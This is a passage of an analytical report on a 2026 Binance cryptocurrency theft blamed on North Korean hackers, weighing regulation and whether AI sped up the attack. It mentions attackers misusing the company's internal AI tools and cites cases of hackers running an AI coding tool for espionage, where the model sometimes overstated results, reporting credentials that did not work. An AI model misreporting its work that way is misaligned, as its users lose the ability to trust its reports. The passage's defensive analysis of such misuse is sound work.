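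Binance chose the reviewers and is paying them, but they still have reputations to protect. Mandiant in particular has many other clients who would care if it approved a badly flawed system. A published report would be most useful if it covered which systems the reviewers could examine, whether they saw the surviving logs, and what they couldn't confirm. It could include all this without revealing how to get into the signing service.

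### Other exchanges and regulators

Binance said it published its findings early partly so that the industry could learn together. The most useful lessons for other exchanges are probably in the details it withheld. Binance could share those privately, and other exchanges may have tightened their signing rules without announcing it, since publicity would also help attackers.

Deribit, a crypto derivatives exchange, and Binance removed API keys linked to SignalPlus, a trading software company, after Binance's founder Changpeng Zhao warned of a possible problem. API keys let outside software use a customer's exchange account. Smith (2026) reported on 5 November in *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning* that the cause, scope and impact were unconfirmed. Nobody has shown a connection to the Binance theft, so the removal is better seen as a response to a separate warning.

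On 30 October, Michael Selig, the chair of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, cited the $6.3 billion loss to argue for new rules as the agency sought public comment on a possible framework for retail crypto trading, EconoTimes reported. The framework was still a proposal, and registration under it would be optional. It wouldn't have changed anything at Binance unless Binance had registered and the framework had included requirements for signing transfers.

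The FBI's request to block the thieves' addresses and the Abu Dhabi freezing order concern only this theft, so neither created a general security rule for exchanges.

Before the theft, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already required financial companies, including authorised crypto firms, to test their systems and report major incidents. Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong already required licensed exchanges to keep a minimum share of customers' crypto offline. These rules don't govern Binance's main exchange, but they can serve as a rough test of how it protects its assets of about $157 billion.

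| Rule | Minimum kept offline | Most that $157 billion would leave in hot wallets |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 2024 | 80% | $31.4 billion |
| Japan, 2020 | 95% | $7.9 billion |
| Hong Kong, 2023 | 98% | $3.1 billion |

Only Hong Kong's minimum for offline storage would have kept the hot wallets' balance below the amount stolen, and it would still have allowed a theft twice the size of the Bybit theft. Offline storage rules can limit losses, but they don't stop a signing service from approving a thief's request. Japan's financial regulator had also published its policy on strengthening exchanges' cybersecurity before the theft, in April 2026, so it wasn't a response to Binance either.

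It isn't clear whether regulators in Abu Dhabi, Dubai or the EU have opened inquiries into Binance's controls, and supervisors often examine a company without announcing it. Abu Dhabi Global Market's regulator is probably best placed to investigate, because Binance must meet its capital rules. It could ask for the technical findings that Binance won't publish, and require limits on hot wallets or signing as a condition of doing business there.

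## Judging what part AI played

Several news outlets linked the theft to AI before Binance had explained how the thieves got in. An AI-accelerated attack is one that AI made faster, cheaper or larger than the attackers could otherwise have managed. Showing that the Binance theft was one requires both evidence that AI was involved and a reason to think that without it the thieves would have needed more time or people, or would have stolen less.

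### The early claims

On 30 October, Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* Eric Schiffer's warning that the theft signalled a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking". The warning is mainly a forecast about other attacks and could come true even if the Binance thieves never used AI. Two days later, The Korea Daily's *AI hacking — FBI Blames North Korea for $8 Billion Crypto Heist* (2026) called the theft itself "AI hacking". Its $8 billion figure is about a quarter higher than the highest estimate from any analytics firm, which is a reason to be careful with the label too.

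The most influential claim came from a Bloomberg article of 2 November, *North Korea's Hackers Supercharge Crypto Heists With AI Skills* (Kim, 2026), which other outlets summarised the same day. Kim wrote that AI had given TraderTraitor "a powerful new tool" and was helping it find valuable crypto businesses to attack. The evidence was the opinion of people who study the group. Park Seong-su, a researcher at the security company Zscaler, said AI tools had greatly reduced the skill such operations require and made them much faster. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at TRM Labs, said the techniques in TraderTraitor's recent operations point to extensive use of AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Helps North Korean Hackers Target High-Value Crypto Firms* (2026). Neither, as quoted, identified a message, recording or piece of code from the Binance attack that AI had produced.

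The claim that the hackers used AI became firmer as it spread. Constantin (2026) states it as fact in the headline, *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, but the article itself describes hackers who "may be using AI" and notes that nobody has confirmed it.

Roberts (2026) made a narrower argument in the Fortune article *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*. He found no evidence that AI agents (systems that choose and take a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction) had directly carried out the attack. But he thought the speed of the theft, and of the later transfers to thousands of wallets, suggested that the North Koreans were at least using AI to "hone their tradecraft", much as office workers use it to get more done.

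All of these articles appeared before Binance published its findings on 3 November, and what they said about how AI might have helped the attackers was mostly guesswork. The findings mentioned AI twice, but the AI was not the attackers' own in either case.

### Four ways AI can appear in an attack

Intruders can use an AI product as bait or misuse the AI tools of the company they have broken into. They can also use AI to research targets, write code or fake a face on a video call. Some of what they use may be ordinary automation, which is software that follows fixed instructions. People often mistake it for AI because it is so fast.

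| Event | Which of the four it fits | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June: an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloads an altered installer | AI product as bait | Binance's findings |
| September: fake recruiters interview another engineer by video | Possibly attackers using AI | No public evidence of AI |
| 20 October: attackers use Binance's AI tools to reach two wallet engineers' devices | Company's AI tools misused | Binance's findings |
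| 29 October: most of the money leaves in about 20 minutes | Ordinary automation | Blockchain records |
| Afterwards: the money passes through thousands of wallets | Ordinary automation | Elliptic's analysis |

#### Bait

The AI coding tool helped the attackers in June only by attracting a victim. Any other program that engineers were searching for would have worked just as well, and attackers were using altered downloads long before AI tools became popular.

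Landymore (2026) gave this incident far too much weight in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and letting AI write it. The engineer was trying to install a coding tool, and the attackers' route to the wallets began with a different engineer. Nothing in Binance's account suggests that AI-written code let the attackers in.

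#### The company's own tools

The misuse of Binance's internal AI tools matters more, because it led the attackers to the device where they found the credential they needed. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued that the only new element in the attack was the use of the victim's own AI tools. He said of the attackers' other methods that "None of it required a model."

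How much the AI contributed depends on details that Binance hasn't published. If the tool had permission to log in to engineers' computers and run maintenance tasks, attackers who took over an account could have used that permission as they would any remote-management program, and the AI would have been incidental. But if they asked the tool in plain language who worked on the wallets, and it searched internal documents for the answer, it might have saved them days of looking around. The theft would then partly meet the definition of an AI-accelerated attack, even though the AI belonged to Binance.

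#### The attackers' own AI

The attackers would have had most to gain from AI in the September interviews. One of the fake interviewers appeared on live video and shared an account full of personal photos and videos, all of which AI can now generate or alter. But a real person with a prepared story can achieve the same thing. The Straits Times' *Five things to know about North Korea’s TraderTraitor hackers* (2026) lists fake job offers and malware as the group's usual methods.

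*How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026) gives one of the few relevant statistics. Vijay Balasubramaniyan, chief executive of Pindrop Security, said that North Koreans made up 1 in 343 applicants for jobs at its customers in 2025 and 1 in 47 in 2026. He attributes this sevenfold increase to cheap and plentiful AI tools for faking video and voices.

These figures cover North Koreans who apply for jobs at foreign companies, whereas at Binance they pretended to be the employer. The increase could also come partly from better detection, or from new customers in industries that North Koreans target more often. Pindrop sells protection against faked voices and video, so it benefits commercially if the problem looks large. Even so, a sevenfold rise in one year is hard to explain by better detection alone, and the rise makes it more plausible that North Korean groups have AI tools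 that could help with a fake interview.

### Telling a script from an AI agent

The best evidence on AI's role comes from the laundering, because anyone can study its timing on public blockchains. Analysts agree that people didn't approve each transfer by hand. Eric Jardine, the head of research at Chainalysis, concluded from the frequency and scale of the transactions that "It had to have been done by a computer" (quoted in Sabin). Chainalysis had never seen such automated laundering before, according to the headline of van Rooyen (2026).

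A rough calculation supports Jardine's view. Elliptic counted about 1,300 operations an hour on the Tron blockchain at the peak. If each person prepared and approved one transfer a minute, that rate would have required about 22 people working without a break. A simple program on one computer could easily handle that volume.

A high transaction rate only rules out people working by hand. It could come from a script, since an exchange's withdrawal system makes payments all day without any AI and a thief's program can do the same. It could also come from many AI agents working at once. To tell a script from an agent, an investigator has to look at how the system makes decisions, particularly when something goes wrong.

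Suppose a program tries to swap 100 ether and the trade fails because the price has moved. A simple script sends the same order again. A better script tries the next service on a prewritten list. An AI agent could work out why the trade failed, split the order into smaller pieces and find a service the launderers had never used. A skilled person could do the same, but would usually need minutes or hours. Quick, sensible reactions to unfamiliar problems at any time of day would therefore be good evidence of an agent.

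Elliptic found nearly the opposite. According to 品傳媒's *Elliptic追蹤幣安駭款* (2026), the launderers' software blindly repeated operations that had failed, new methods appeared only every few hours, and activity paused in a pattern that resembled human working hours. This looks like scripts that people updated during their shifts. It supports the view of Elliptic's Tom Robinson, quoted by Greig, that the laundering was "on autopilot", probably with human oversight. Robinson was cautious in the Elliptic report, saying that "nothing we have seen demonstrates an AI agent making decisions", according to Radar Digital.

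The automatic triggers that Pierce Vaughn of Chainalysis described don't need AI either. A programmer can write a simple rule that forwards a wallet's balance when it is above a certain amount. A script can also easily forward funds repeatedly. 品傳媒 reported that each stolen dollar on Tron changed addresses about nine times on average.

The delay that THORChain's outage caused the launderers is also evidence against an agent, though only weak evidence. An agent free to look for other routes might have found some within minutes, but the alternatives may have been too expensive or too small.

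Elliptic's finding is convincing, but it covers only the decisions visible in the transfers. If an AI agent were running simple scripts and checking on them every few hours, Elliptic would see much the same pattern. More importantly, AI may have written the scripts. A program that retries failed transfers leaves the same record on a blockchain whether a person or a model wrote it. Roberts could therefore be right that the hackers use AI to improve their work, but moving money through thousands of wallets is poor evidence for it.

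Better evidence of AI use would have to come from elsewhere, such as a seized server containing instructions to a model, or an AI company that recognised the hackers' accounts and read their requests. If the hackers ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers, no AI company would have those records. The hackers' habit of destroying their tools makes it less likely that investigators will find such evidence at Binance.

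### Size, speed and the Bybit comparison

Much of the argument that AI played a part starts from the size of the theft. Constantin quotes Ari Redbord of TRM Labs calling it "an inflection point", since North Korea took roughly as much in one evening as in the previous six years combined. A jump that large can make it seem that something must have made the hackers far more capable.

But the amount stolen depends mostly on how much the victim kept within reach. If two exchanges use the same signing system, the same intrusion and nearly the same program would empty their hot wallets, whether they held $600 million or $6 billion. If Binance had kept half as much in its hot wallets, the thieves would probably have stolen about half as much, but that would not be evidence that they had used half as much AI.

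The number of blockchains involved is somewhat better evidence of AI use than the amount stolen. TRM Labs counted ten networks from which the thieves took assets, and Elliptic counted eleven. Several of these networks need different software, and on Ethereum the thieves prepared their own contract. AI could have saved them a lot of programming. But TraderTraitor has robbed crypto companies for years and presumably already has tools from earlier thefts.

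The FBI blames the same group, TraderTraitor, for the Bybit theft, which was about a quarter as large. Its February 2025 notice about that theft didn't mention AI. The investigation for Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used, traced the theft to a developer's laptop that the attackers had compromised on 4 February, and it also explained the attack without AI. Investigators could therefore account for what was then a record theft without it. The hackers may still have used AI, because a chatbot that helps someone write a convincing message leaves no trace on the victim's computer, and investigators may have had no reason to look for one.

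The timing doesn't suggest that the attackers sped up either. The Bybit theft took place on 21 February 2025, 17 days after the attackers compromised the laptop. At Binance, they compromised the second engineer's computer in or shortly after September and stole the funds on 29 October. If the break-in was in September, they needed between four and eight weeks, or roughly two to three times as long as at Bybit. Counting from the June incident, they needed more than four months. The launderers also converted the stolen ether into bitcoin much more slowly than after the Bybit theft.

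Binance may have been a harder target, in which case AI could have shortened an attack that would otherwise have taken even longer. Two cases are too few to tell. But anyone who cites the theft as evidence of faster attacks should explain why the intrusion took longer than the previous one.

The theft has a reputation for speed partly because TRM Labs put the preparation at 36 hours. That figure covered only the steps visible on blockchains, but Sabin reported it without explaining this limit.

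#### What a proper comparison would need

The most useful measure would be the time from first entry to theft, across many intrusions at companies with similar defences. Investigators would also need to know how many people took part and for how long. If ten people needed six months for a theft in 2023 and three people needed two months for a similar one in 2026, the attackers would have cut the work from 60 person-months to six. AI would be one possible reason, along with experience and reusable tools.

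The number of attackers is particularly uncertain. Experts told Kim that TraderTraitor may have only a dozen or so members, though that is an estimate of the group's size, not of how many people worked on this theft. If so few people did steal $6.3 billion, AI might help explain how. But North Korea has thousands of hackers, so the core team may have had a lot of help with the fake recruiters, the malicious software and the laundering.

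Failed attacks matter too, because AI may help hackers mainly by letting them try more targets at once. Binance reported stopping 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026. If it published the same figure for each year since 2022, and noted any changes in how it counted them, outsiders could see whether attempts had become more frequent as AI tools improved.

### Intrusions with better evidence of AI

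AI developers have documented attacks in which AI clearly did much of the work. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding tool to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The group succeeded against only a few of its targets. The model sometimes overstated its results, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

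A few months earlier, Anthropic had described a criminal who used the same tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. That case involved less money than the Binance theft, but it fits the term "AI-accelerated" better because one attacker did work that would normally need a team.

Anthropic could estimate AI's share because the hackers were using its service, so it had records of what they asked and what the model did. Some outside researchers complained that the report on the Chinese group gave too little technical detail for them to check it. Nobody has published similar records for Binance, so outsiders can't tell whether the hackers there used AI less, and they may have used it just as heavily.

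The cases with the most similar targets are several intrusions that Google described at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The suspected North Korean group, which Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, used AI for social engineering (manipulating people into giving access) and abused AI coding assistants, which engineers rely on, to spread malicious software, according to Reddy (2026), in *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*. This is good evidence that North Korean hackers have worked this way against crypto companies, but it doesn't show that they did so at Binance or how much time the AI saved.

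Some sources look more official than they are. In April 2026, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) linked AI to the thefts from KelpDAO, Drift and a third crypto company, Zerion. It said North Korean groups had used AI for social engineering, deepfakes and automated searches for weaknesses. The entry is from an incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly wealthy countries. But AI generated the summary from press coverage, and the OECD warns readers not to treat it as the organisation's official view. Citing it to confirm the press reports would count the same evidence twice.

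### Does Binance belong to the trend?

One reason to include Binance is that, by its own account, the attackers used its internal AI tools to reach the wallet engineers' devices. Without the credential on one of those devices, the theft might not have happened. The other evidence is circumstantial but still meaningful. Carlsen and Park, who study this group professionally, believe that AI has changed how it works. Google has found suspected North Korean hackers using AI against similar companies. AI could already do most of the work in an espionage campaign in 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. It would be surprising if some of the world's most successful thieves had ignored a tool that most programmers now use.

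That argument makes it likely that the attackers used AI somewhere. But it applies to almost any skilled attack in late 2026, so without evidence beyond the widespread use of AI, the Binance theft isn't a particularly good example of AI-accelerated crime, despite its size.

The case against including it is that every known step has an ordinary explanation. North Korean hackers had already used fake recruiters and infected downloads successfully. The amount stolen reflects how much Binance kept in its hot wallets, and the intrusion seems to have taken longer than the one that led to the Bybit theft. The evidence is easiest to inspect for the laundering, where Elliptic found scripts and people working in shifts. Segal's opinion carries some extra weight because he didn't blame AI deepfakes, even though his company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls and could have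 benefited if he had.

His argument has a gap, though, because an attack that didn't require AI may still have used it. AI can make an old method take much less work without changing what the victim sees. A fake recruiter who once needed a day to prepare for each engineer might now need ten minutes, yet the engineer would receive the same kind of message and coding test.

There is therefore strong evidence that AI agents didn't run the theft or the laundering, but much weaker evidence that AI didn't help people prepare. It is reasonable to call the Binance theft a case of misused company AI, but calling it AI-accelerated hacking would require evidence that AI saved the attackers significant time or work, and none of the reports provides it. Binance may be able to provide some if its internal AI tools logged requests and the attackers didn't delete the log. The company could then show what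 the attackers asked on 20 October and how quickly they reached the two engineers' devices afterwards.
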